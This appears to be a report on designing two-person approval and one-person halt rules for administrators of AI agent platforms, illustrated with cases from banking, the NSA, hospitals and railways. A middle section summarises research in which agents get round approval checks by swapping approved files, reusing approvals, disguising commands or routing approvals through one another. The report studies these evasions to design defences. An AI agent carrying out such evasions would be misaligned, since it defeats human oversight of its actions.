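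An organisation can reduce these risks by removing only the control that causes the delay. During outages, Google Cloud lets its engineers open a customer's data without waiting for the customer's approval, but they can't bypass the list of people allowed to reach it, and customers of supported services can still see a log of the access. An emergency login could likewise let someone halt agents without waiting for an approver, but not let them delete an agent or read its files.

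## What a two-person rule does, and when it fails

A login's holder can still misuse whatever powers its limits allow. A bribed support worker who stays under the hourly cap and picks an agent with an open case passes every automatic check. Under a two-person rule, the holder who requests an action and a separate approver must both authorise that same action before it takes effect, so the bribed worker must also deceive or corrupt the approver.

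### What counts as a two-person rule

Separation of duties and after-the-fact review both resemble a two-person rule but protect less. Under separation of duties, which NIST lists as control AC-5, a company that hosts agents might have one team issue logins for the administrative tool and another team use it. A member of either team can still do their own part alone, whereas a two-person rule requires two people to complete a single step. A review after the fact also involves a second person, but it happens too late to prevent the action.

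One person with two logins is harder to spot. Many administrators have two accounts, because NIST advises them to use an ordinary account for ordinary work and a privileged one for security functions. If the software checks only that the two accounts differ, such an administrator can approve his own request. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a similar flaw in a program that records what AI agents do and controls changes to them. The program created a signing key for any new name a user entered, so one person could propose a change under one name and approve it under another. It now accepts only keys that an operator has listed with a known identity and role, and it compares the keys as well as the names. However, anyone who can add names to that list can still invent an approver.

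The check also has to be in the part of the system that carries out the action. In *ContextNest* (2026), a system that controls which documents AI agents may rely on, the component that changes a document's status prevents even senior reviewers from approving versions they wrote themselves. If the system only hid the "approve" button from the author, he could send the approval command directly.

### From bank vaults to the NSA

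Banks used the two-person rule long before they had computers. A bank may divide the combination to its vault between two employees, so neither can open it alone. The US military applied the rule to nuclear weapons. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both.

NIST's version for computer systems is control AC-3(2), dual authorization. Each organisation decides which commands need two people, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) applies the control to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. At least one of the two people must be a designated custodian, so two ordinary engineers can't approve each other's requests. According to the standard, the rule is particularly important because private companies have limited means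 of vetting their staff against sophisticated adversaries.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to introduce the rule on a large scale after Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. In June 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators (The Washington Times, 2013). Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reported that he was considering requiring two people of comparable authority and experience to be present before anyone opened highly sensitive data. He later announced that administrators could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and that only teams of two could enter the server rooms. Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a report that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

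Three years later, in August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General reported that the rule was only partly in place. Auditors had found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, and the NSA had no guidance on managing the keys. Two people at the door provide little protection if either can open a rack while the other is looking elsewhere. Government Executive (2017) nevertheless listed two-person access among the steps the NSA had "implemented". The agency had also failed to reduce the number of people with privileged access. The auditors examined whether the NSA had installed its controls, so their findings don't measure how many leaks the rule prevented.

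### One approval, step by step

Suppose a caller tells Maria that he is the supermarket's head of security and asks her to transfer agent 4471 to a new owner's address. The company requires two people for such a transfer. A sound procedure would work like this:

1. Maria enters the request, with the agent's number, the new address and the case number.
2. She gives her reason and attaches the evidence for it, such as a recording of the call.
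3. The software stores the exact command and computes a fingerprint of it, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character.
4. It sends the request to an approver whom Maria did not choose.
5. The approver, Daniel, reads the command itself as well as Maria's reason. He rings the supermarket on the number in the company's own records.
6. If he is satisfied, he confirms with his own security key. The software checks the fingerprint again, carries out the command once and logs both names.
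7. If nobody answers within half an hour, the request expires.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) provides evidence for the third and sixth steps. Jing, an independent researcher, built a system in which an AI agent proposes commands and a separate program decides whether they may run. In the first version, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would carry it out. An agent could therefore obtain approval for a harmless file, replace its contents and run the replacement. Of seven such swaps, two deleted a decoy file. Once the system checked the file's contents again just before running it, none of the seven worked. In a broader set of 31 tampering attempts, the same check raised the share blocked from 61% to 90%.

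Jing also found that agents could sometimes reuse an old approval. The system blocked 78% of these attempts at first, and all of them once each approval expired after a single use.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) makes a similar point with European payment rules, which tie the code a customer enters to the amount and payee he sees, so a thief who obtains the code can't use it for another payment. But the customer has to see the right details. If Daniel's screen showed only "routine ownership update", the software could tie his approval to the exact command even though he didn't understand it.

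The last step needs a default for when nobody responds. For a transfer, the safe default is refusal, and Jing's system treats an unanswered request as denied. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a method for building company agents in which the agent stops and saves its work before anything takes effect, and developers test what happens after both rejection and approval.

The rule must also cover changes to itself, or a holder could switch it off, act alone and switch it on again. In *NovaFabric*, one person can strengthen a protection, but lowering the number of required approvals takes a second person.

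### How much harder it makes an attack

To illustrate the benefit of a two-person rule, suppose a platform has 50 holders, and each has a 2% chance of being compromised in a single campaign of bribes or deceptive calls. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98^50, or 63.6%. If holders can act alone, this is also the attackers' chance of success.

If any two holders can approve an action together, attackers need to compromise two. The chance that exactly one is compromised is 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49, or 37.2%. Subtracting that from the 63.6% chance that at least one is compromised leaves a 26.4% chance for two or more.

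The platform can lower the attackers' chances by making 5 of the 50 a separate group of approvers. The attackers then need at least one of the 45 requesters (a 59.7% chance) and at least one of the 5 approvers (a 9.6% chance), so their chance of getting both is 5.7%. If the software also picks the approver at random, the attackers need that particular person, and their chance on a single request falls to about 1%.

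These figures again assume that holders are independent, which is unrealistic because attackers can use one stolen login or bribed holder to reach the next. The right-hand column of the table drops this assumption. There, the attackers start with the requesters, and their first success raises their chance of compromising each remaining holder from 2% to 20%.

| Who must approve | Independent | After a first success, 20% each |
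|---|---|---|
| One holder | 64% | 64% |
| Any two holders | 26% | 64% |
| A requester and any of 5 approvers | 6% | 40% |
| A requester and one approver picked at random | 1% | 12% |

With dependence this strong, a rule that lets any two holders pair up adds almost no protection, because an attacker who gets one login will nearly always get another. Separate approvers still help, and selecting them at random helps much more. But random selection is of little use if an attacker can keep resubmitting a request until it reaches a compromised approver, so each new approver must be able to see earlier refusals.

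Staffing is also tight, since five approvers who each work 40 hours a week average barely more than one person on duty around the clock.

### The rule applied to the two Twitter cases

A two-person rule would probably have kept President Trump's account online in 2017. If Duysak thought the account was a fake, a colleague would have had a good chance of noticing its nearly 42 million followers. If he meant the deactivation as a gesture, he would have had to persuade a colleague who wasn't leaving that day to join him.

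A second approver might not have helped, because that person could have been another contractor with a long queue and a few seconds for each case. The "two keys" that Twitter discussed but never built would have worked best if someone senior who handled few requests had held the second key.

The 2020 attack is a harder test. The callers deceived four employees, the first of whom had no access to the administrative tools, so they had up to three logins that might have worked there. If any two people with access could approve a change, two logins would have been enough, one to make each request and the other to approve it. If only a separate group could approve changes, the attackers would have had to find and deceive someone in that group, but they were already using Twitter's internal websites to find out whom to call.

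Even so, the rule would have made the attack slower and easier to notice. The attackers targeted 130 accounts, so they might have needed up to 130 approvals. An honest approver who saw requests to change the login details of Obama, Biden and Musk in one afternoon would surely have raised the alarm. Every extra call would have given another employee a chance to report the callers, as some did. The attack might still have succeeded unless the approvers also used hardware keys or confirmed each change with the account's owner.

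The outcome would also have depended on which accounts the rule covered. Some of the accounts with short usernames that the attackers stole first may have had fewer than 10,000 followers, the threshold John Adams proposed.

### What hospitals have found about second checks

A two-person rule depends on approvers noticing when something is wrong. Much of the evidence on second checks comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient.

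The evidence on double-checking medication is not very encouraging. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies, of which ten were observational, two were randomised trials, and one was a randomised trial in a simulated setting. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that only three of the 13 were of good quality. One found a significant link between double-checking and fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that two checkers prevent more errors or harm than one.

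In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in paediatric care. The nurses nearly always did the required double-check, but the second nurse rarely worked independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning that the first nurse told the second nurse something that could influence the result, such as the dose she had calculated. Errors were no less frequent or serious with primed checks than with a single nurse checking, according to the abstract reprinted in IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors full text*.

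The same study found fewer and less serious errors when nurses double-checked without being required to, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020). This may be because a nurse who asks for a check when she is unsure wants a real answer, or because more careful nurses ask for more checks and would have made fewer errors anyway. An observational study can't easily separate these explanations.

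Where double-checking helps, the benefit may be small compared with the time it takes. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines, a 29% reduction but only 0.86 fewer errors. Westbrook and colleagues timed the average double-check at 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Combining the two gives roughly 124 hours of checking for each error prevented, though the figures come from different hospitals and decades.

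An Australian hospital let one nurse check medicines that had previously required two nurses. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year, according to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*. These numbers are too small to show that the change was safe, particularly since staff may not report every error.

Simulations show more closely how the checks fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, double-checking caught none of the 29 recorded errors that it could still have caught. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, staff detected or avoided a median of 6 out of 8 planted errors and hazards, but completed a median of only 1 of the 7 items in the double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which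 was the item checked most often. The staff could evidently find errors, so lack of skill does not explain why they skipped most of the double-check.

These results apply only partly to administrative tools. The nurses were looking for honest mistakes, while a two-person rule also has to deal with deliberate abuse. The rule may deter a holder who wants to take down an account out of spite, because a colleague has to see the request, and medication-check studies can't measure that deterrence. But a dishonest holder or a skilled caller will make a request look right, and an approver who overlooks an honest error is unlikely to detect a fabricated justification.

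Software can also enforce the rule more reliably than hospital policy can. In observational studies, compliance with hospital double-checking rules ranged from about 50% to almost 100%, whereas a tool can block a command until a second person approves it. The tool can't ensure that the second person thinks about the request independently. The rule is therefore likely to work better against one person's malice or impulse than against mistakes, and worst against a deception that would fool both people.

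### Habit, rank, collusion and absence

Approvers stop reading when almost every request is fine. If one request in 1,000 is wrongful and Daniel handles 20 a day, he will see a wrongful one about every 50 working days. He may also assume that Maria has checked the details, while she assumes that he will. The most useful remedy is to reserve the rule for a few dangerous actions. Zhao and colleagues similarly advise concentrating double-checks on higher-risk situations. The tool could also make Daniel enter the agent's number from the original case instead of clicking a button, and the platform could occasionally send him a false request that he should refuse. Zhao and colleagues found only four studies of ways to improve compliance among nurses. Reminders, feedback and barcode systems seemed to help, but the evaluations were limited.

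An approver may consent almost automatically when the person asking outranks them. Junior nurses may hesitate to question medicine that a senior colleague has prepared, and a support contractor would probably find it just as hard to refuse a vice-president. Alexander's condition that the two people have comparable authority addresses this problem. It also helps if the approver reports to a different manager. If a superior had ordered either of the changes to Grok's instructions, a reviewer who worked for the same superior would have offered little protection.

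Two people who agree to abuse the tool can defeat the rule. In the Saudi case one insider led to another, and customers allege the same at Coinbase's contractor. But recruiting an approver is risky because he may report the request. Suppose 10% of colleagues would accept, 45% would refuse quietly and 45% would report it. A corrupt insider who keeps asking until someone accepts or reports him would have an 18% chance of finding an accomplice before being reported.

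Rotating the duty, as NIST suggests, breaks up settled pairs but also introduces a corrupt insider to more colleagues. Picking the approver at random and at short notice avoids this, because the insider doesn't know whom to bribe. If a contractor supplies the support staff, the platform can draw approvers from its own employees, so that one corrupt team leader doesn't control both the requester and the approver.

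A two-person rule may fail because no approver is available. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip the check. Holders of an administrative tool can't skip it if the software enforces it, but they can share a password, leave a session open for a colleague or approve a batch of requests in advance. Each of these lets one person act alone while the system records two. To keep the rule working on busy nights, a platform has to pay for enough approvers. Otherwise requests must wait. Waiting does little harm when someone wants to delete an account, but it can be disastrous when someone wants to halt an agent that is emptying one, so whether a halt should need two people is a separate question.

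### Can an AI agent be the approver?

An AI approver would be available all night, read every request in full and have no career to protect. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports that automated approvers are increasingly replacing people, and cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running. Jing cites Microsoft guidance in which, for example, one agent prepares financial transactions and another validates them.

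Jing tested how well current models judge such requests. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were told to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 cases five times. Overall, they permitted 78% of the openly dangerous operations and 95% of the attempts to disguise a forbidden command.

Those figures make the models look worse than they would be as approvers. A good approver should refer a doubtful request to a person, but Jing counted a request for human confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an unattended agent might grant its own request. By this count, GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous operation, although it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its answers.

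The models' inconsistency is a more serious problem. When given the same case five times, the models gave consistent answers in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. An attacker can exploit this by resubmitting a refused request. If an AI approver has a 20% chance of accepting a bad request, five attempts give the attacker a 67% chance of success, provided the answers are independent. A refusal should therefore stand until a person has reviewed it.

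Two agents may also be less independent than two people. If they run on the same model, text that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Jing also quotes an industry analysis which warns that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". Jing's experiments excluded collusion between agents, so it is unclear how often agents do this.

Designers have begun to forbid agents from getting around a refusal by going through another agent, as in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that can extend themselves, lets an agent pass powers to the agents it creates but not grant any to itself. It also reserves certain approvals for humans.

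A useful test from *Approve What, Exactly?* is whether the requesting agent can interfere with the approval. Similarly, a password and a one-time code work as two factors only if a thief can't steal both in the same place. An approving agent that reads messages from the requesting agent fails this test, because those messages may contain instructions that take it over. A human approver can also fail it by confirming requests on a computer that the requesting agent controls.

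People can also take control of an AI approver by editing its instructions. Anyone who can both edit them and make requests can get their own requests approved without a second person. The changes to Grok's instructions suggest this is a realistic danger.

A program with fixed rules is more predictable. In Jing's full system, such a program checked each command, and a sandbox in the operating system limited what the command could reach. Together they cut the success rate of 117 disguised commands from 98% to 8%. The sandbox accounted for the drop from 31% to 8%. The system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks. These are one researcher's results on his own set of cases, and he has submitted the work for publication. Such a program can't replace Daniel, because it can check whether a command is permitted but not whether the supermarket really asked for it.

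An AI agent should therefore not count as either of the two people. It can still serve as an extra check that may refuse a request or refer it to someone, but never approve it. Both people would still have to agree, so the agent could not authorise a wrongful action, although its mistaken refusals would delay some legitimate ones. Daniel should see its verdict only after he has reached his own, or it may influence him, like the second nurse who already knows what answer to expect.

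## Should one person be able to halt an agent?

Waiting for an approver usually does little harm when the order is to delete or restart an agent, but a great deal when it is to halt an agent that thieves are using to empty an account. The case for asymmetric rules, which let one authorized person pause an agent but require two people for other actions, is based on this difference.

The argument has three premises:

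1. Delay in halting a harmful agent costs more than a wrongful pause.
2. Staff can undo a pause.
3. Holders rarely abuse the power to pause, because the audit log names them.

If these premises are true, one person should be able to pause an agent, but it should take two people to resume it, delete it or change who holds these powers. Each premise has exceptions, and a competent attacker will look for them.

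### Stop buttons, refineries and trains

For factory machines, engineers have settled on an emergency stop that one person can trigger. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops (ISO 13850), requires that a single human action activate the stop. It must work at all times and override everything else the machine does, without impairing protective functions such as the release of a trapped person.

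The stop holds until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine, so restarting takes at least two separate steps. The standard therefore supports making a restart harder than a stop, but not requiring a second person, since one worker can perform both steps.

ISO also requires engineers to design the machine so that a worker can decide whether to press the button without considering what will happen next. The machine has to stop without creating new hazards or needing further help, if necessary by running through a set shutdown sequence. Pausing an AI agent isn't automatically safe in this way, since the agent may be halfway through a bank transfer. A platform that wants its staff to pause agents without hesitating has to make pausing safe first.

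A worker beside a machine can usually see the danger, but an oil refinery worker who smells a leak may not know what a shutdown would do to the rest of the plant. California's refinery rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, therefore divides the authority. Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious injury. Any employee may also recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the qualified operator in charge of the unit, who has the authority to order it.

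California adopted the rule in 2017. Perez traces its shutdown provisions to a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Amendments proposed in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025) would leave those provisions unchanged. That suggests the division of authority is workable, though it doesn't show how many accidents the rule has prevented.

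The employer must document every recommendation as well as every shutdown, so warnings that the operator rejected stay on file. A platform could likewise let any employee recommend a halt, have one holder on duty decide, and log the recommendations the holder rejects. That record could help expose someone who had paid the holder to ignore complaints.

When a recommendation gets no answer, people may act on their own, as railway passengers have done. On current trains in Britain, according to Perez, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common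 ten years later, around 100 passengers left a train on their own initiative. An agent's owner who reports a hijacking and hears nothing may also do something drastic, such as cutting off every service his company uses. The platform should at least confirm at once that a holder has the report.

### When a wrongful pause is expensive

Some evidence suggests that failures to halt agents are common. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm, and in about 80% of them no stop occurred. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. But neither figure shows whether these failures do more harm than halting agents by mistake. Perez's data covers only incidents in which AI caused harm,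 so it probably includes few cases where someone halted a harmless agent.

It is plausible that delay usually does more harm than a wrongful pause when a single agent is involved, but that often isn't so for a whole fleet. If one person can pause every agent on a platform, an attacker who bribes or deceives that person can use the halt to stop thousands of businesses in a minute. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that a halt triggered too aggressively could itself cause disruption and economic harm.

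Even a halt made in good faith can affect far more people than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. Twitter's block on verified accounts in 2020 similarly stopped weather offices that had not been hacked from posting.

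Attackers also target stopping mechanisms. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software built to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely. Perez recounts that they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Whoever wrote it probably cared more about preventing a shutdown than causing one, but an intruder who controls the stopping mechanism may be able to do either.

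The best reply is to restrict the one-person rule to individual agents and require an approver for any pause above the hourly cap. This means admitting that the first premise is false for fleets, but the premise still holds in the more common case where one agent misbehaves.

A cap doesn't help when a thief needs to stop only one agent, such as the one that watches a company's network for break-ins. Requiring two people to pause such an agent would be risky too, because thieves who hijack the agent could use its access to do a lot of harm before a second person approves the pause. It would be better for the pause to start a standby copy with fresh credentials, or to call in a human team, so that one person can stop the agent without leaving the network unwatched.

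### When staff cannot simply undo it

On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment, fire and explosions killed 47 people.

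Shutting down a burning locomotive was reasonable, and requiring a second person's approval would have helped only if that person had known what was holding the train. Perez notes that regulators responded with rules about securing parked trains, not about who may shut down a locomotive.

An AI agent may also be keeping something in place, such as a booking that it renews every ten minutes so that it doesn't expire. The owner is more likely to know this than a support worker like Maria, so the platform can ask each owner in advance what a safe pause involves, such as finishing the current payment and accepting no new ones. Maria's button would then carry out those steps.

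But if thieves control the agent, the current payment may be going to them. Maria would then need a second button that cuts the agent off immediately. Machinery standards also distinguish a controlled stop from an immediate cut of power. One person should be able to use either button, with the safe pause as the default.

Some costs also outlast the pause. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to Perez. A supermarket that can't rely on its delivery agent may likewise switch platforms and never return. This supports keeping pauses short more than it supports adding an approver, since an hour-long pause is much less likely than a six-month one to drive a customer away.

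The more serious problem is that restarting a paused agent is also risky. Suppose Maria correctly halts a hijacked agent, and a caller then persuades her colleague to restart it. The thieves regain control just when the staff believe they have solved the problem and stop watching. Wrongly restarting an agent can be much worse than wrongly halting one, because the only harm from an idle agent is the work left undone, while a hijacked agent can do anything its credentials allow.

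Aviation regulators require less evidence to ground an aircraft than to let it fly again. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the order 20 months later, and each aircraft still needed a list of corrections before it could fly. A platform can't keep an agent halted that long while it investigates, but it can require two people to check that the thieves are gone before restarting it. It can also restart the agent in stages, perhaps allowing one small booking before restoring access to the bank account.

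Requiring two people to resume an agent makes every wrongful pause last longer. To limit this delay, the holder who ordered the pause could have two minutes to cancel it alone. That is long enough for Maria to notice that she has swapped two digits, but probably too short for a caller to talk her out of a correct decision.

### Holders whom the log does not deter

The audit log does little to deter a departing worker such as Duysak or an outsider with a stolen login. It also doesn't deter an authorized person who has been tricked into believing she is stopping a fraud. It may even make her act faster, because if she didn't act, the log would show that she had ignored a warning.

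The claim about deterrence is therefore the weakest of the three, and a platform has to make up for it by setting caps and removing departing staff's access early.

The threat of punishment can also deter people from pausing an agent when they should. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but pilots do so in only about 3% of such approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation report that Perez cites. Pilots may continue for reasons other than fear of blame, such as confidence that they can still land safely, but the figure shows that people may fail to stop even when they have both the authority and the duty to do so. A support contractor who could lose her job over one mistaken pause has an extra reason to wait. Platforms should tell holders plainly that they won't punish honest mistakes, and should review ignored warnings as carefully as wrongful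 pauses.

### What a second approval costs

The choice between one person and two depends on how often holders are wrong and how much each error costs. For a pause, requiring a second approval pays when

(1 − *q*) · *r* · *W* > *q* · *H* · *d*

where

- *q* is the share of halt orders that are justified;
- *r* is the share of wrongful halts that an approver would stop;
- *W* is the cost of a wrongful halt;
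- *H* is the harm that a misbehaving agent does per minute;
- *d* is the delay in minutes while the holder waits for approval.

The left side is the average harm per order that the approver avoids by preventing wrongful halts, and the right side is the average harm per order from delaying justified ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with halt authority order 100 halts and 95 are justified. A harmful agent costs its victims $10,000 a minute, and getting a second person's approval takes five minutes, so delaying the justified halts costs 95 × $50,000, or $4.75 million. The approver stops four of the five wrongful halts. Requiring approval saves money only if those four would have cost an average of more than $4.75 million ÷ 4, or about $1.19 million each.

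If an idle agent costs its owner $500 a minute, wrongly pausing it for an hour costs $30,000, about a fortieth of the break-even figure. In that case, one person should be able to pause the agent alone.

The threshold changes a good deal with the share of justified halts and the approver's speed. The next table keeps *H* at $10,000 and *r* at 80%:

| Justified halts | Approval takes 1 minute | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
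|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $1.24 million | $6.19 million | $37.1 million |
| 95% | $238,000 | $1.19 million | $7.13 million |
| 90% | $113,000 | $563,000 | $3.38 million |
| 50% | $12,500 | $62,500 | $375,000 |

The row for 90% shows roughly how much the argument depends on deterrence. If the log didn't deter holders and they ordered twice as many wrongful halts, the threshold for a five-minute approval would fall from $1.19 million to $563,000. An ordinary wrongful pause would still cost far less than that, so the case for letting one person pause an agent still holds without the third premise.

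The size of a fleet has little effect on whether halting it should require a second approval. Wrongly pausing 5,000 agents does about 5,000 times as much harm as wrongly pausing one, but delay also does 5,000 times as much harm if thieves control them all. The main difference is that an order to pause every agent is more likely to be a mistake or an attack, because thieves rarely hijack them all at once. If only half of such orders are justified, a second approval is worthwhile once a wrongful halt does more harm than about six minutes of the abuse that the halt is meant to stop. For a single agent, if 95% of halts are justified, the threshold is 119 minutes. Fleet-wide halts may also do more harm per agent, because customers can't switch to another agent on the same platform.

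The same formula gives a different answer for resuming an agent. Suppose again that 95% of requests are justified, approval takes five minutes and the approver stops 80% of wrongful requests. Delaying a justified request now loses only $500 a minute, so a second approval is worth requiring if a wrongful resumption would cost more than about $59,000. A hijacked agent doing $10,000 of harm a minute would exceed that in six minutes. The difference between halting and resuming therefore comes from the costs of waiting, even if people judge both equally well.

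These results depend on an optimistic value for *r*. In the hospital studies, second checkers often missed errors. If approvers caught only 40% of wrongful halts, the break-even cost for a pause would double to about $2.38 million. The formula also leaves out the harm done when approvers refuse a justified halt. If they refused one in 100, and each refusal allowed another hour of harm, the original break-even cost would rise from $1.19 million to $1.33 million.

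Halting an agent may also harm different people than delaying the halt would. An owner loses money while his agent is idle, but a hijacked agent may rob strangers. If the platform counts only its own customers' complaints, it will underestimate the harm of delay and favour requiring too many approvals for a halt.

### When an attacker chooses the moment

The formula uses the average cost of a wrongful pause, but an attacker can choose a time when a pause costs much more. In the earlier example, a rival of the supermarket would pay Maria to pause agent 4471 on the last Friday before Christmas. Suppose each idle minute then costs $20,000 and the pause lasts four hours. The attack costs the supermarket $4.8 million, four times the threshold. If the platform's other 99 wrongful pauses cost $30,000 each, the average is only about $78,000, which is too low to require a second approval under the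 formula.

A platform could calculate the threshold separately for critical agents and dates. Even then, an approver might not prevent the attack, because a caller who deceives Maria may also deceive Daniel, the approver. If Daniel would detect only one in five such deceptions, *r* falls to 0.2 and the break-even cost rises to $4.75 million, almost exactly the cost of the attack.

An attacker who wants a halt to fail can also choose when to act. He can hijack the agent at three in the morning, when one approver is on duty, and keep that person busy with a long phone call. If approval takes 30 minutes, the delay alone costs $300,000. Each additional required approver gives the attacker another person to distract.

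Attackers also respond to the rule. If one holder can halt an agent, attackers have more reason to bribe holders, and the share of wrongful halts may rise. A platform that has counted five wrongful halts in 100 under a two-person rule can't assume the rate will hold without it. The platform needs protection that works even when its estimates are wrong, and limiting how long one person's pause can last provides it.

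### Pauses that lapse

Lido, a cryptocurrency service made up of programs on the Ethereum network, uses such a limit. Its token holders govern it by vote, and a vote to pause a program may take several days, according to Lido's *GateSeal*. The token holders therefore let a committee pause certain important programs immediately, including the one that handles withdrawals. Three of the committee's six members must agree. The programs restart automatically unless the token holders vote to extend the pause.

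Lido set the length at 11 days, which is twice the time its voters need to react, plus one day. This implies a reaction time of five days. Doubling it leaves time for a second vote if too few people take part in the first.

According to *LIP-28*, published on the vote-tracking service Goverland, a different committee can make a timed pause indefinite only if five of its six members agree. Lido's newer mechanism, which Goverland also describes, lets a committee pause a program once, then removes that power until a vote restores it. This prevents the committee from ordering consecutive short pauses that amount to a permanent halt.

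Even Lido's short pause takes three people, so it isn't a precedent for letting one person act alone. Lido also doesn't show that the design works in an emergency, because nobody had triggered the earlier mechanism in three years, as Lido's *CircuitBreaker* acknowledges. Lido's useful idea is that a longer halt should need more people's consent. Perez similarly proposes that government orders to halt AI systems expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary.

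Lido's method can be used to set how long a pause on an agent lasts. If an approver normally has half an hour to respond, a pause could last twice that plus a 15-minute margin, or 75 minutes. At $500 a minute, a wrongful pause would then cost at most $37,500. The Christmas attack would cost $1.5 million instead of $4.8 million. That is still more than the $1.19 million threshold, so the platform should also alert the owner immediately and let two people end the pause early.

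When a pause lapses, the agent starts again without anyone's approval, although resuming is supposed to need two people. If Maria paused the thieves' agent, they would only have to keep Daniel from answering for 75 minutes.

Railways once treated silence in the opposite way. Perez quotes an 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway that required a driver to stop after running over a detonator, a small explosive charge laid on the rail as a warning. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Some security specialists would apply a similar default to agents. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time, so that agents don't run indefinitely.

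The better default depends on whether it is worse to stay halted too long or to resume too soon. Customers can't take out their money while Lido's withdrawal program is paused, but a train that moves too soon may hit another one. With an AI agent, people may not know which mistake would be worse when the 75 minutes run out.

A partial restart avoids some of the danger. When a platform accepts an agent, it can require the owner to list a few low-risk tasks that the agent may resume if nobody confirms the pause. Agent 4471 might repeat its standing bookings with known haulage firms, but not pay a new supplier or change a delivery address. Two people would have to approve the return of its other powers. Some shelves might still be empty, but thieves would gain little from silencing the approver. The platform must be able to separate the low-risk tasks from the rest, which will be easier for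 a booking agent than for one that writes and runs its own programs.

Once her first pause lapses, Maria should also lose the power to pause that agent alone. Otherwise, if she had been bribed, she could order another pause every 75 minutes. Her colleagues could still pause the agent if thieves really had taken control of it.

### A proposed set of rules

This report proposes the rules in the following table. The time limits and the cap of 20 are illustrative, and a platform should adjust them to its own response times.

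| Action and scope | Who may order it | What happens if no second person answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent, up to 20 an hour | One holder | After 75 minutes the agent resumes its listed low-risk tasks |
| Pause a fleet, or more than 20 agents an hour | Two people | One holder may use break-glass access once, for 15 minutes |
| Revoke an agent's identity | Two people; one holder may cancel its current credentials | The agent keeps its identity and gets new credentials if it restarts |
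| Delete an agent | Two people, with seven days' notice to the owner | Nobody can delete it |
| Resume an agent fully | Two people; whoever paused it may cancel within two minutes | It stays paused until the 75 minutes run out, then resumes only its listed tasks |
| Change the holders | Two people to add one or widen his powers; one to suspend a colleague's access | Additions wait; a suspension stands until two people review it |

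The software should pick the second person at random from the separate group of approvers. The cap of 20 also needs a matching limit on the total across all holders.

Break-glass access to a fleet is the riskiest item. A wrongful 15-minute pause of 5,000 agents at $500 a minute each would cost $37.5 million. This access is defensible only because thieves who had taken over much of the fleet could do more harm than that while the holder looked for an approver. A platform that can afford to keep two approvers on duty at all times should probably omit this exception.

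One holder should be able to cancel an agent's digital keys. Thieves may have copied them, and pausing the agent won't stop thieves from using the copies elsewhere. The platform can also replace cancelled keys with new ones. Revoking the identity by which banks and suppliers recognise the agent should take two people, because that identity is much harder to rebuild.

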